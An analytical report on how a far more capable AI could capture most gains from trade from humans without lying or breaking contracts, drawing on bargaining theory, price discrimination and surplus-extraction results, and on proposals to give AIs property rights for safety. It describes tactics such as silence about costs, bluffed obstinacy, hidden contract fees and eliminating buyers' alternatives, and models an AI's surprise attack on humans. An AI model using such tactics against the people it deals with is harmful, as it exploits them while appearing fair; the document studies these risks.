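# How much of the gains from trade a far more capable AI could take without lying or breaking a contract

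## What is being divided, and what makes an exchange formally fair

People trade because each side gives up something it values less than what it gets. A baker would rather have the coin than the loaf and the customer would rather have the loaf, so both gain from the exchange. Economists call their combined improvement the gains from trade, or the surplus. The price determines how the two sides share it. A price near the top of the range both would accept gives almost all of the surplus to the seller, and a price near the bottom gives almost all of it to the buyer. In either case, both sides agreed and nobody cheated.

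The split matters much more if one party is an AI system far more capable than the people it deals with. Even if the system never lies, never threatens anyone and performs every contract it signs, it could be extremely good at finding the end of the range that suits it. How much of the surplus could it take that way, and could people end up worse off than if they had never dealt with it?

### A machine that costs 60 and is worth 100

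Suppose an AI sells a person a machine that costs it 60 to supply and is worth 100 to her. The surplus is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, here 40. A party's reservation price is the worst price it would accept, which is 100 for her and 60 for the AI. A party's outside option is what it gets if the deal fails (known in negotiation studies as the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). Assume for now that both outside options are zero, so that without a sale the AI avoids the cost of 60 and she goes without a machine.

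A party's share of the surplus is its gain over its outside option, divided by both parties' gains together. Three prices give very different shares:

| Price | Buyer's gain over having no machine | AI's gain | AI's share, no other seller | AI's share, another seller at 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35 | 5 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 50% | 80% |
| 99 | 1 | 39 | 97.5% | no sale |

In the last column, another seller offers the same machine at 85. The buyer's outside option rises from zero to 15, because the machine is worth 100 to her. She will no longer pay the AI more than 85, so the gains to be divided between them fall to 25. At a price of 80, she still gets a machine worth 100 for 80, but the AI's share, as defined, has risen from half to four fifths, because buying from the AI rather than the other seller gains her only 5.

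The share an AI takes can mislead unless the amount at stake is given with it. When the other seller is in the market, an AI that takes everything at stake between them still leaves her 15 better off than with no machine, whereas without the other seller, an AI that takes 97.5% leaves her only 1 better off. Most of her protection comes from her outside option of buying from the other seller.

### The rules the AI keeps

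In this report, an exchange is formally fair if it involves no false statement, force, theft or broken contract. The AI may stay silent about another shop that sells the machine at 85, but it must not tell her that nobody sells the machine for less. It may also bargain hard, for example by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, a single final offer that the other side can only accept or refuse.

These rules are stricter than ordinary haggling in one respect, because they forbid the AI to lie about the lowest price it would accept. A human seller might swear he cannot go below 90 when he would take 70. The rules are looser than the law in other respects, since the law counts some silences and half-truths as fraud. The fairness is only formal because the rules cover how the parties reach a deal and don't limit the price or how much each side gains.

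The ban on force has to cover threats as well. If the AI could say "buy at 99 or I will wreck your workshop", it could set her outside option, and the arithmetic above would no longer show that anyone is protected.

### What "far more capable" consists of

"Far more capable" runs together several advantages that a system might have separately.

- It may know the goods better: how soon the machine will break, what it costs to run, what next year's model will do.
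- It may know the person better. A seller who can tell from her past purchases that she would pay 100 has little reason to open at 80.
- It can compute contracts, working out what every clause of a forty-page agreement is worth in every circumstance, while she reads the price and the delivery date.
- It may be able to wait. If she needs the machine by Friday and the AI does not mind selling it next year, delay costs only her.
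- It may be able to commit, which means placing a binding and believed restriction on its own later choices. Against a price that the seller really cannot lower, there is no point in arguing.
- It can choose the moment, and make its offer on the day her old machine fails.
- It can deal with a great many people at once, and arrange each deal in the light of all the others.

Knowing and computing come with intelligence more or less by definition, but an AI's ability to wait and to commit depends on who pays for its hardware, whether it has its own deadlines, and whether anyone can verify its promises. A very capable system might even be impatient, because it could use the computing time it spends haggling over 40 for something more valuable. A superhuman negotiator's intelligence alone is therefore not enough reason to assume that it has all seven advantages at full strength.

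### Trade and property as protection for people

Several writers on AI safety propose relying partly on ordinary commerce to keep people safe, and their proposals raise the question of how the gains from trade would be split.

The most formal version comes from Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and an owner who finds that it has the wrong goals will shut it down or retrain it. Such an AI has nothing to lose, so it and the humans each do best by striking first. Salib and Goldstein propose changing the payoffs by giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for injuries. In their model, a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker and ends the game. A trade is worth only 3 to each side, but the parties can repeat it, and after 1,667 trades each side has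 gained more than it would have from an attack.

The 3 comes from a small example in which a buyer and a seller start with 1 each. The buyer values the good at 6 and pays 3 for it, so each ends with 3. The trade creates four units of value, which are split evenly because the example assumes a price of 3. Any price between 1 and 5 would leave both sides at least as well off as before. If the AI sells at 4.90, it ends each round with 4.90 and the human ends with 1.10. Trade then overtakes attack after 1,021 rounds for the AI and after 4,546 for the human. Peace is still better for both in the long run, although the simple model ignores discounting and so counts later gains as much as early ones. The argument for peace therefore holds even when the split is very lopsided, so it gives no reason to expect an even one.

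The same gap appears in their argument that human work will keep its value. It rests on comparative advantage, the principle that it is worth hiring someone less able than yourself if your own time has a better use. In their example, a lawyer named Alice bills $1,000 an hour and could do her taxes in half an hour. She hires Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300, because doing the job herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Alice would therefore have paid anything up to $500. Comparative advantage doesn't determine whether Betty gets $490, $300 or $30, which depends on Betty's other clients and on what Alice knows about them. Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy through such trade, though they don't think this is guaranteed. They also say the argument fails if an AI is short of the same energy that keeps people alive, because it would rather have the energy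 than the workers, or if it has no meaningful constraints at all, because it would have no need to trade.

Guive Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* does not depend on human labour. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, claims that AIs that own property will want property rights in general to stay secure. He asks why the other 49 American states do not expropriate Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth, since they have the votes to change the Constitution and would win a war. His main answer is that everyone would then wonder who was next and stop investing. He argues that AIs that had developed within the human system of property would leave human holdings alone for the same reason, even when people lived only on the returns from what they owned.

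In AXRP's *48*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Daniel Filan challenges Assadi on this. Filan says property rights are useful because many parties need them to work productively, so AIs might respect the property only of those who contribute. Assadi replies that today's productive AIs will become obsolete, and no AI that expects to be overtaken wants a norm that lets the unproductive lose everything. This answer is decent if AIs keep improving and the older ones keep their savings, but weaker if the older ones can simply upgrade. Assadi also expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property whatever happens, through higher wages and investment, and he does not see this as a failure of the scheme. People can own a shrinking fraction of a growing total without becoming poorer, but letting them keep their property guarantees them less than it may seem to.

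A third version centres on the freedom to refuse. In *Gaming the Future*, an online series updating a book she wrote with Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, Allison Duettmann (2024) wants civilisation to grow through voluntary cooperation. In its second chapter, *2. Skim the Manual* (2025), she counts an interaction as voluntary when people can refuse it without anyone forcing them into it. Property settles who may use scarce things, contracts let people bind themselves to later performance, and prices sum up what buyers and sellers each know about their own needs and costs. She thinks such a system lasts as long as no single actor dominates, because each participant expects to lose more from living among cheats than they might gain by cheating today.

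Critics reply that a lawful trade with a superintelligence need not leave people better off. Voluntary exchange has been good for humans, they point out, but has done very little for orangutans, who are poor at taking part in human society. Having something to sell may not be enough either. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The horses could have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. A system that respected property could also ruin people if it understood them well enough. It could sell them addictive things, or lead them through a series of trades, each of which they accepted, until they owned next to nothing. People make systematic mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a deal is good for them. Anyone who could reliably tell good trades from bad would already have solved much of the problem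 of giving AIs the right values, and relying on voluntary trade looked attractive because it seemed to avoid that problem.

The two camps can both be right, because they are largely measuring from different baselines. Salib, Goldstein and Assadi compare trade with war and theft, and even a bad bargain looks good next to those. The critics compare it with never having made the trade.

### The ceiling, and three ways past it

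Measured from the critics' baseline, people do have one solid protection. Write *v* for what the machine is worth to the buyer, *p* for the price, *c* for the AI's cost and *u* for her outside option. If she understands the deal and is free to refuse it, she accepts only when

*v* − *p* ≥ *u*

and it follows that the AI's gain, *p* − *c*, can never exceed *v* − *c* − *u*. In the example that is 40 when she has no alternative and 25 when another seller offers the machine at 85. Intelligence does not appear in the formula. A better negotiator can push the price up towards her reservation price, and a perfect one can reach it, but at that point the AI has the whole surplus and she is exactly where she would have been without the deal. One more unit and she walks away.

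The protection depends on its assumptions, and an AI can get around it in three ways while following every rule of formally fair exchange.

She may misjudge the deal. Suppose she pays 90 and overlooks a service fee of 30 in the contract. She expects to gain 10 but loses 20. If the service costs the AI nothing to provide, the AI makes 60, which is 1.5 times the entire surplus.

Other people's deals may worsen the buyer's alternatives. Suppose the AI wins over the other seller's remaining customers by making each of them an offer that suits them, until he closes. The buyer then pays the AI 99 and gains 1. She is right to accept, but she is 14 worse off than when she could still buy from him at 85.

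Or her outside option may have shrunk by the time they bargain. If she spends 30 fitting out her workshop for the machine before the two agree on a price, that money is gone whether or not she buys, and she will still pay up to 100. At a price of 95, she is better off accepting than refusing, but she ends up 25 worse off than when she started.

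## Bargaining theory: patience, commitment and walking away

At any price between 60 and 100, neither the AI nor the buyer is worse off than without a deal. Bargaining theorists try to predict where in that range they will settle.

The simplest procedure gives the AI nearly all the gains from trade. It offers the machine at 99.99 and says it will make no other offer. The buyer gains one cent if she accepts and nothing if she refuses, so she accepts if she cares only about money. But this works only if she believes the offer is final. If she expects the AI to come back tomorrow at 90 rather than lose the sale, she refuses. Much of the theory concerns when such a claim is believable and what happens when it isn't.

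### An even split between equals

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two fully rational people would divide a gain, and he left the haggling itself out of the model. His solution is the division that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible, counting each gain from what that party has if they fail to agree. For the machine, the product is

(*p* − 60)(100 − *p*)

which is largest at a price of 80, an even split.

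With those fallback positions fixed, only attitudes to risk can move the bargain away from an even split. Suppose the buyer fears going without a machine, so that her satisfaction grows only with the square root of her gain, while the AI is indifferent to risk. The AI then gets two thirds of the 40, and the price rises to about 87.

Nash assumed that the two people are "equal in bargaining skill", which seems to exclude a superhuman negotiator. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in their survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that he was moving away from economists' long-held view that the outcome depended on some vague "bargaining ability". Nash's bargainers are fully rational, so nothing about their psychology matters beyond their preferences, and a more intelligent party has no advantage over someone who already plays perfectly. Intelligence can still help the AI if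 real people play worse than that, or if it puts the AI in a stronger position, with more time, less to fear or a threat that people believe.

### Offers and counter-offers

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling itself. One party proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. Whoever refuses makes the next proposal, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Earlier offers are not binding. In the best-known version, the only pressure to agree is that both parties prefer to have their gains sooner. A discount factor measures this preference. If it is 0.9, a gain one round from now is worth 90% of the same gain today.

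Call the AI's discount factor δ₁ and the person's δ₂, and count the surplus as 1. Let *x* be the share the AI gets when it proposes, and *y* the share she gets when she proposes. If she refuses the AI's offer, she can have *y* one round later, which is worth δ₂*y* to her now. The AI has no reason to offer her more than that, and she has no reason to take less. The same holds with the roles reversed, which gives the two equations that Roldán (2017), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, uses to summarise the model:

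1 − *x* = δ₂*y*

1 − *y* = δ₁*x*

Substituting the second into the first gives *x* = 1 − δ₂(1 − δ₁*x*), and therefore

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Now suppose the AI's factor is 0.99 and the person's is 0.9. If the AI proposes first, it gets 0.1 / 0.109, or about 92%. If she proposes first, it gets 0.99 times as much, about 91%. The machine sells for roughly 96.70 in the first case and 96.30 in the second, so going first makes very little difference. Both can work out what waiting would bring, so they agree in the first round, but she still pays more than she would if she were as patient as the AI.

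Rubinstein proved that she can't do better by insisting on half, provided that neither side believes threats the other would not want to carry out. Shaked and Sutton later gave a short proof. Let *m* be the worst result the AI could get as proposer, and *M* the best she could get as proposer. She will accept anything above δ₂*M*, so *m* is at least 1 − δ₂*M*. The AI can always refuse her offer and wait for *m*, so *M* is at most 1 − δ₁*m*. Together, these bounds imply that *m* is at least *x*. Swapping best and worst shows that the AI can't get more than *x* either, so *x* is the only possible result. The proof works only for two parties. If three people must all agree and their discount factors are at least one half, any division can result from an equilibrium, meaning a set of plans that nobody gains by changing alone.

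When offers follow each other very quickly, it stops mattering who starts. Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the discount rates, the speed at which a delayed gain loses value for the AI and for the person. The AI's share approaches

*r*₂ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂)

If 0.99 and 0.9 are daily discount factors, the discount rates are about 0.010 and 0.105 per day, and the AI gets 91%. The split depends only on the ratio of the two rates. If both parties were a thousand times more patient, the AI would still get 91%, even though neither would lose anything noticeable from an afternoon of haggling. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, find it odd that the outcome should depend entirely on such a marginal feature. This is a good reason not to take the exact percentages literally.

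Reply speed matters too. Abreu and Gul point out that, even when offers are very frequent, the split depends on each side's discount rate multiplied by the time it needs to make a counter-offer. Suppose the AI and the person are equally impatient, but the AI replies within a minute and she takes an hour. Refusing an offer then delays her counter-offer sixty times as long as it delays the AI's, and the AI gets 60/61 of the surplus, about 98%. The AI's speed gives it this advantage even without greater patience, though she could remove it by using software that replies for her.

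The result also depends on the form the cost of delay takes. Rubinstein considered bargainers who lose a fixed sum each round instead of a percentage. Suppose the AI proposes first. If a round costs the AI one cent and the person two, the AI gets the entire surplus. If the costs are reversed and the AI still proposes first, it gets one cent. An AI running on expensive hardware could easily have the higher cost.

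People also settle because they fear that the talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that when this fear drives the bargaining, the model's outcome approaches Nash's solution as the risk per round becomes very small. Impatience and the risk of collapse can both affect the outcome. At the same daily discount rates, adding a chance of about 10% per day that something ends the talks and leaves both sides with nothing cuts the AI's share from 91% to 65%. Patience gains the AI little if collapse is the main worry.

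Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, adds a reason for a strong party to hold back. In his model, taking a tougher line risks a breakdown, and whoever expects the bigger share loses more if talks fail. At a price of 97, the AI would lose 37 and the buyer 3. In his basic model the two sides therefore split the gains evenly, although he can also build in unequal bargaining strength.

### Why an AI might be patient

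In these models, the AI gets 92% because it loses less by waiting than the person does. How much it loses depends on its circumstances. An AI with no deadline, whose owner can borrow cheaply, loses little if the sale happens next month. An AI running ten thousand negotiations can let one stall while the others bring in money, whereas the buyer has one workshop and no machine. Making thousands of sales also makes the AI less averse to risk, because losing one in a hundred is a predictable expense, while a single failed purchase can ruin a buyer's month.

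A bargainer's patience can depend on its circumstances rather than its intelligence. A firm whose model will be obsolete in six months is in a hurry to make a deal, however clever the model is, while a person with savings and an old machine that still runs can wait a long time. An AI agent's owner may even be able to choose how patient it is.

The AI may not need to be patient, as long as people can't tell whether it is. *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* models bargaining in which one party doesn't know which of two discount rates the other has, and either party may be a stubborn type that never changes its demand. The uninformed party gets almost exactly what she would get if she knew she faced the more patient type. An AI that isn't allowed to lie about its deadlines could get this advantage by keeping quiet about them.

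### Commitment

The economist Thomas Schelling described bargaining in 1960 as a "struggle to establish commitments to favorable bargaining positions". He also stressed how hard it is to make a genuine commitment. A seller who announces a last price of 99 will still prefer selling at 90 tomorrow to not selling, and the buyer knows it. A vending machine has no intelligence, but it avoids this problem because buyers can't negotiate its price down.

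If both sides can commit, they may fail to reach a deal. Nash studied a game in which two parties each make one final demand at the same time and get nothing if the demands add up to too much. Every division of the surplus is an equilibrium, and so are some failures to agree. In Crawford's (1982) model, which Binmore and colleagues summarise, the parties can back down but learn only later how much they lose by doing so. Deadlock still happens, and increasing that loss doesn't necessarily make it rarer.

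Abreu and Gul showed that even a small chance of real commitment can affect how two bargainers split the gains. In their model, each side is probably rational but has some chance of being an obstinate type, which names one demand and never accepts less. Rational bargainers pretend to be obstinate, and each waits for the other to give in.

To see who gives in, suppose there is a 1% chance that the AI will never take less than 80% of the gains, and a 1% chance that the person will never take less than half. Suppose also that the AI's daily discount rate is 0.01 and the person's is 0.1.

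She could concede now and get 0.2. She loses a tenth of that, 0.02, for each day she waits, and gains an extra 0.3 if the AI gives in, so waiting is worthwhile only if the AI has at least about a 6.7% chance of giving in each day. The AI could concede and get 0.5. It loses 0.005 for each day it waits, so it needs only a 1.7% daily chance that she gives in. In equilibrium, each side gives in at the rate that makes the other just willing to wait. Because the AI gives in at 6.7% a day, it must be the obstinate type if it is still holding out after 69 days, while she gives in at 1.7% a day and would need 276 days to prove the same about herself.

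Those two dates can't differ, because a rational party gives in as soon as it knows the other never will. The person therefore has to make up the difference by conceding at the very start with a probability of 97%, according to the formula for this case in *Bargaining and Reputation* (Levin, 2006). The AI gets its 80% almost at once, although it is 99% likely to be bluffing. It doesn't have to lie, because it only repeats its demand and never mentions whether it could accept less.

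In Abreu and Gul's model, if many different obstinate demands are possible, the first bargainer's share approaches *r*₂ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂) as the probability that each side is obstinate shrinks towards zero. This is the same share as in Rubinstein's model, so patience still affects the split when bargainers can gain from a reputation for obstinacy.

But obstinacy also protects people. In the example, if 32% of people like her were truly unbending instead of 1%, the contest would be even. At 50%, the AI would have an 84% chance of giving in at once. Many people in laboratory experiments do refuse low offers, so her position may be stronger than it looks. People also pretend to be obstinate in the laboratory. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran the Abreu–Gul game with obstinate types built in, and their subjects imitated those types.

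A buyer does worst when only the AI might be obstinate. Abreu and Gul build on the game theorist Roger Myerson's result that, when offers are frequent, a side that might be obstinate gets what an obstinate bargainer would demand almost immediately if its opponent is certain to be rational. This holds however small the chance of obstinacy is and whichever side is more patient. An AI is in this position if it knows a buyer well enough to be sure she would give in, while she can't rule out that it is obstinate. Knowing her character could then help the AI more than greater patience would.

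### When an alternative counts

The buyer's other main protection is the rival seller at 85, from whom she would gain 15. If we put that 15 into Nash's solution as her fallback, she gets 15 plus half of the remaining 25, so the AI's price drops from 80 to 72.50.

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argue that this is a mistake. If two equally patient bargainers would have agreed on 80 anyway, she already gains 20, so a threat to leave for a gain of 15 is not credible. An alternative matters only if it beats what she would get by bargaining, because otherwise she would not take it. When it does, it sets the minimum she can gain from the deal. Their laboratory results fitted this outside option principle better than the conventional calculation.

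| Prices under different assumptions | No other seller | Another seller at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash's solution, with buying elsewhere as her fallback | 80 | 72.50 |
| Rapid offers, equal patience | 80 | 80 |
| AI proposes first, discount factors 0.99 and 0.9 | about 97 | 85 |

Having another seller to turn to adds nothing to the buyer's gain when she bargains with an equal, but it adds nearly 12 when she bargains with the patient AI. The stronger the AI is as a bargainer, the more her result depends on that other seller. He also makes obstinacy less effective. Because she can gain 15 by buying from him, she will never accept a gain of 8, so the AI can't profit by pretending that 8 is the most it will ever allow her.

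Bargaining power also depends on who can leave, and when. In the usual model, a party can walk out only after refusing an offer, as in a bazaar, where the seller can call the customer back. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, compared this with "high-tech" markets, where the party making an offer can also leave as soon as it is refused. The party who refuses then can't count on making a counter-offer, which gives whoever proposes first far more power. His experiment confirmed the difference after he accounted for the many subjects who disliked unequal splits. Deadlines can have a similar effect. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* models bargainers who can build a reputation for carrying out their threats, and finds that power shifts to whichever side can influence the deadline. Whoever designs an online shop chooses these rules, so an AI that ran the shop as well as the negotiation could, for instance,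 make an offer expire the moment a customer declines it.

### How speed can hurt a seller

So far we have assumed the AI knows the machine is worth 100 to the buyer. If it doesn't, its ability to make offers quickly can work against it.

Suppose that half of all buyers value the machine at 100 and half at 70, and that the AI can't tell them apart. Charging 100 and selling only to the first half would bring an average profit of 20 per buyer, while charging everyone 70 would bring 10. But once the first half have bought, the remaining customers value the machine at 70, and the AI has a reason to cut the price for them. The buyers who would have paid 100 expect this. If one of them expects a price of 70 in the next round and has a discount factor of 0.9, she will pay at most 73 now, because waiting is worth 27 to her. If rounds come about ten times as often, her factor per round rises to about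 0.99 and she will pay at most 70.30.

Ronald Coase put forward the Coase conjecture in 1972. As Kim states it, a monopolist selling a durable good to patient buyers charges the competitive price straight away, because buyers who expect lower prices later hold back. Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986), in *Foundations of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture*, proved that as the time between offers shrinks, prices fall to the lowest value any buyer has, or to zero. Their proof covers stationary strategies, in which the past affects behaviour only through who is left to buy. If everyone knows that an AI seller can reprice a thousand times a second, it is close to the worst case for a seller.

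The AI has ways to keep buyers from waiting for price cuts. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989), in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly*, dropped the restriction to stationary strategies and found that, as offers become more frequent, any profit from zero up to the full monopoly profit can be an equilibrium. A seller may hold its price because one cut would convince everyone that more were coming. This result requires a market in which the bottom price would bring no profit, so it doesn't help the AI in the example, which can always sell at 70 and make 10. That AI could instead promise by contract to refund every buyer the difference if it ever charges less. Cutting the price from 100 to 70 would then earn it 10 on each new customer and cost it 30 on each old one. Buyers can see that it won't cut, so those who value the machine at 100 stop waiting. The promise works because of the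 AI's perfect record of keeping contracts, which had looked like a protection for people.

People still have to believe in the commitment. Kim studied a seller who might be able to bind itself to a price and chooses that price rationally. Even a seller who is bound ends up charging the competitive price unless buyers think it likely enough that the seller is bound.

### What the weaker side can do

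The buyer can also commit, for example by sending a human or software delegate with no power to pay more than 70. If the AI believes this, it must choose between a gain of 10 and no sale, and she gets 30 of the 40. But she doesn't know the AI's costs, so she risks losing worthwhile deals. If the machine actually cost 75 to supply, her delegate would walk away from a possible gain of 25.

A more capable AI can defeat the buyer's delegate by committing to a price first. If the AI has already bound itself to a price of 95, her mandate to pay less only prevents a deal, and the AI can publish a fixed price long before she thinks of buying a machine. It may also bypass the delegate and talk to her directly, in which case the mandate holds only if she doesn't give in. Even if the AI moves second, it may prefer to lose the sale, because giving in to one delegate where others can see it would encourage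 the next ten thousand buyers to send their own. She is better off if those buyers share her delegate, because refusing them all would lose the AI many sales.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a different reply in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have done from a fair one. In his example, two players get 12 each if they cooperate throughout and 8 each if they never do. A player should refuse an offer of 9 for herself and 14 for the other, because accepting it would reward the unfair demand. But she can accept 10 for herself and 11 for the other, since both get more than 8 and the other player still gets less than the fair 12. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalised the idea to any number of players, each with a set of outcomes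 in which they don't feel exploited.

Yudkowsky later turned this into a randomized rule for responding to final offers. Suppose the buyer considers half the surplus fair, and the AI offers her 20% by asking 92 for the machine. The AI would gain 32 if she accepted, compared with 20 at the fair price of 80. She should therefore accept with a probability just below 20/32, or 62.5%, so that asking 92 earns the AI slightly less on average than asking 80. The rule is gentler than always refusing, since she accepts even an offer of almost nothing nearly half the time. But if the AI asks 92 anyway, she gains only 5 on average, and more than a third of the time the two of them miss out on a deal worth 40 in total.

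The rule is hard to follow because, once she has been offered 8, accepting is better than getting nothing. For the rule to work, she has to refuse whenever the dice roll requires it, and the AI has to expect that she will. If the AI can predict people well, the rule works better for someone who really would refuse, but it is useless for someone who only says she would.

If the AI must charge everyone the same price, the rule also protects a buyer only when enough other buyers follow it. Suppose followers of the rule accept a price of 92 exactly 60% of the time, while everyone else always accepts it. Asking 92 then earns the AI more than asking 80 unless at least about 94% of buyers follow the rule. Yudkowsky raised this problem in the comments under his post, where he said the penalty for unfair offers has to be steep enough that a few exploitable people don't make those offers profitable.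 An AI that can set a separate price for each buyer would charge followers 80 and everyone else more, so the rule would protect only those who follow it.

Yudkowsky warned that the penalty must also account for the other side's alternatives. If the AI has only one machine and another buyer is ready to pay 92, it loses nothing if the first buyer refuses.

He also left open what a fair split is, and assumed that some "magical" method supplies one. In practice the buyer has to estimate it from what she believes about the AI's costs. If she thinks the machine costs the AI 60 to supply but it really costs 30, the surplus is 70, and the price of 80 that she considers fair gives the AI 50 of it, or 71%. She would accept that price every time, and the AI would only have had to keep quiet about its costs.

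## Economic theory of prices set with superior information

The AI did well in the last example because the buyer didn't know its costs. She has private information too, the most she would pay, but most of the bargaining models above assume that the AI already knows it. Economists have worked out how much this information is worth to her and how a seller might overcome that advantage.

### What it is worth to know the buyer

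In a simple example, a seller with no costs faces many buyers whose values for a product range evenly from 0 to 1. At a single price *p*, a fraction 1 − *p* buy, so the seller earns *p*(1 − *p*) per potential buyer. The most profitable price is 0.5, which earns 0.25. The half who buy are 0.25 better off on average, or 0.125 averaged over everyone. The other half go without the product even though supplying them would cost nothing, which wastes another 0.125 of the possible gains from trade.

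If the seller knows each buyer's value and charges exactly that, which economists call perfect price discrimination, everyone buys. The seller earns 0.5, the entire surplus, and the buyers gain nothing. Half of the seller's extra earnings come from people who used to pay less than they were willing to, and half from sales that didn't happen before.

The buyers have lost their information rent, the surplus a party keeps because the other side doesn't know its reservation price. A buyer with a value of 0.9 used to keep 0.4, without any bargaining skill, because the seller couldn't tell her from someone with a value of 0.5. Suppose the machine costs the AI 60 and buyers' values for it are spread evenly from 60 to 100. The AI's most profitable single price is 80, so a buyer who would pay 100 keeps 20, as much as she would get by bargaining with an equal. She keeps nothing if the AI knows her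 value and can make an offer she believes is final, provided she can't buy the machine from another customer who paid less.

Even a rough estimate of each buyer's value helps the seller a lot. This is how the gains divide in the example with values from 0 to 1:

| What the seller knows about each buyer | Seller earns | Buyers gain | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Which half of the range she is in | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.031 |
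| Which tenth of the range she is in | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| Her exact value | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A seller who can tell only whether a buyer's valuation is in the upper or lower half charges 0.5 to the upper half and 0.25 to the lower. Nobody pays more than under a single price, and some people who couldn't afford the product now buy it, so buyers as a group gain too. But their gains shrink as the seller's estimates improve. With three equal bands, buyers' total surplus falls back to its single-price level of 0.125, and with ten, the seller takes more than 90% of the surplus.

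### How partial knowledge can help buyers

Different kinds of partial knowledge can divide the surplus very differently. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, considered every possible way of sorting buyers into groups, with the seller choosing the most profitable price for each group. Buyers can't lose, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than it would from the best single price, because it can ignore the groups. Together, the two sides can't get more than the whole surplus. Bergemann and colleagues proved that every split within those limits results from some grouping. In the example above, the seller could earn anything from 0.25 to 0.5, and the buyers could get anything from nothing to 0.25.

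Grouping buyers can work in their favour. Suppose the earlier market, where half the buyers value the machine at 100 and half at 70, has 120 buyers. The AI's best single price is 100, which earns it 2,400 and leaves the buyers with nothing. Now suppose a data broker puts all 60 buyers who value the machine at 70 into one group with 20 of those who value it at 100. The AI can earn 10 on each of 80 sales at a price of 70, or 40 on each of 20 sales at 100. Both come to 800, so the AI is willing to charge this group 70. It charges the other 40 buyers 100 and earns 1,600 from them. The AI still earns 2,400 in total, but the 20 high-value buyers in the mixed group gain 30 each.

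The outcome is fragile, since the AI would earn just as much by charging the mixed group 100. In the 2013 working paper, Bergemann and colleagues give an example with five equally common values, from 1 to 5, in which buyers gain 0.6 on average under a single price. They then sort the buyers into groups so that several prices earn the seller the same amount in each group. If the seller always picks the lowest of these prices, buyers gain 1.2, and if it always picks the highest, they gain nothing. The seller earns 1.8 in both cases.

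The outcome for buyers therefore depends heavily on who chooses the groups. Bergemann and colleagues point out that an internet company selling data to sellers would want to sell as much as possible, whereas one that wanted to help consumers would release carefully chosen portions. Even then, it would have to put buyers who value the product equally into different groups at random, and each of them would gain by pretending to value it less. An AI that gathers its own data has no broker to withhold any of it, and it earns most by learning everything it can. Buyers can count on the groupings that help them only if someone else limits what the AI learns about them.

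### Extracting a secret with a side bet

A buyer may not be protected even if she keeps quiet and keeps her data away from the AI. Crémer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, showed that a seller can sometimes earn as much, on average, as if it knew what every buyer would pay. This requires buyers' values to be correlated, so that each buyer's value helps predict the others'.

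Suppose two neighbouring farmers, Ana and Ben, each value the machine at either 100 or 70. The AI doesn't know which, but it knows that their farms are similar and that their values match 80% of the time, whichever value Ana has. It asks Ben for his value. It then offers Ana the machine for 70 if she also takes a bet on Ben's answer. She wins 10 if he says 70 and pays 40 if he says 100.

If Ana values the machine at 70, she thinks Ben will probably say 70 too. The bet is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 to her, so she breaks even on the whole package. If she values the machine at 100, she gains 30 by buying it, but she now thinks Ben will probably say 100, so the bet costs her 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 10 = 30 on average and she again breaks even. The AI makes the same offer in both cases and, on average, collects the machine's full value to Ana without her telling it what that value is. It can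 offer Ben a similar package with a bet on Ana's answer.

Ben has no reason to lie, because his answer affects only Ana's bet. In Crémer and McLean's auctions, the bids serve as the answers, and the seller designs the rules so that each bidder does best by bidding honestly if the others do too.

The weaker the correlation, the larger the bet has to be:

| How often the two values match | Ana wins if Ben says 70 | Ana pays if Ben says 100 |
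|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.31 | 30.31 |
| 80% | 10 | 40 |
| 60% | 60 | 90 |
| 51% | 735 | 765 |

According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), even an arbitrarily small correlation is typically enough to take all or virtually all of the information rent. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) notes that this is puzzling because it suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the people who have it. Crémer and McLean themselves thought the result was contrary to fact.

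*Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) lists the assumptions that critics blame: the buyers care only about their average winnings, the seller knows exactly how the buyers' values are correlated, and the buyers know the correlations exactly too. A very capable AI with records of millions of sales might come close to knowing the correlations. The other two assumptions are about the buyers, and a more capable AI doesn't make them any more true.

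Full extraction assumes that Ana cares only about her average winnings. If she values the machine at 70, accepting the package gives her an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 40, for an average gain of zero. Anyone who dislikes risk would refuse. The AI could offer better terms, but that would give back some of the surplus. At a match rate of 51%, she might have to pay 765 in a deal over a machine worth at most 100, and she may not have the money. Theorists call a cap on what a person can lose limited liability, and *Extraction of the surplus in standard auctions* (2003) cites an earlier proof that either limited liability or risk aversion is enough to make full extraction fail.

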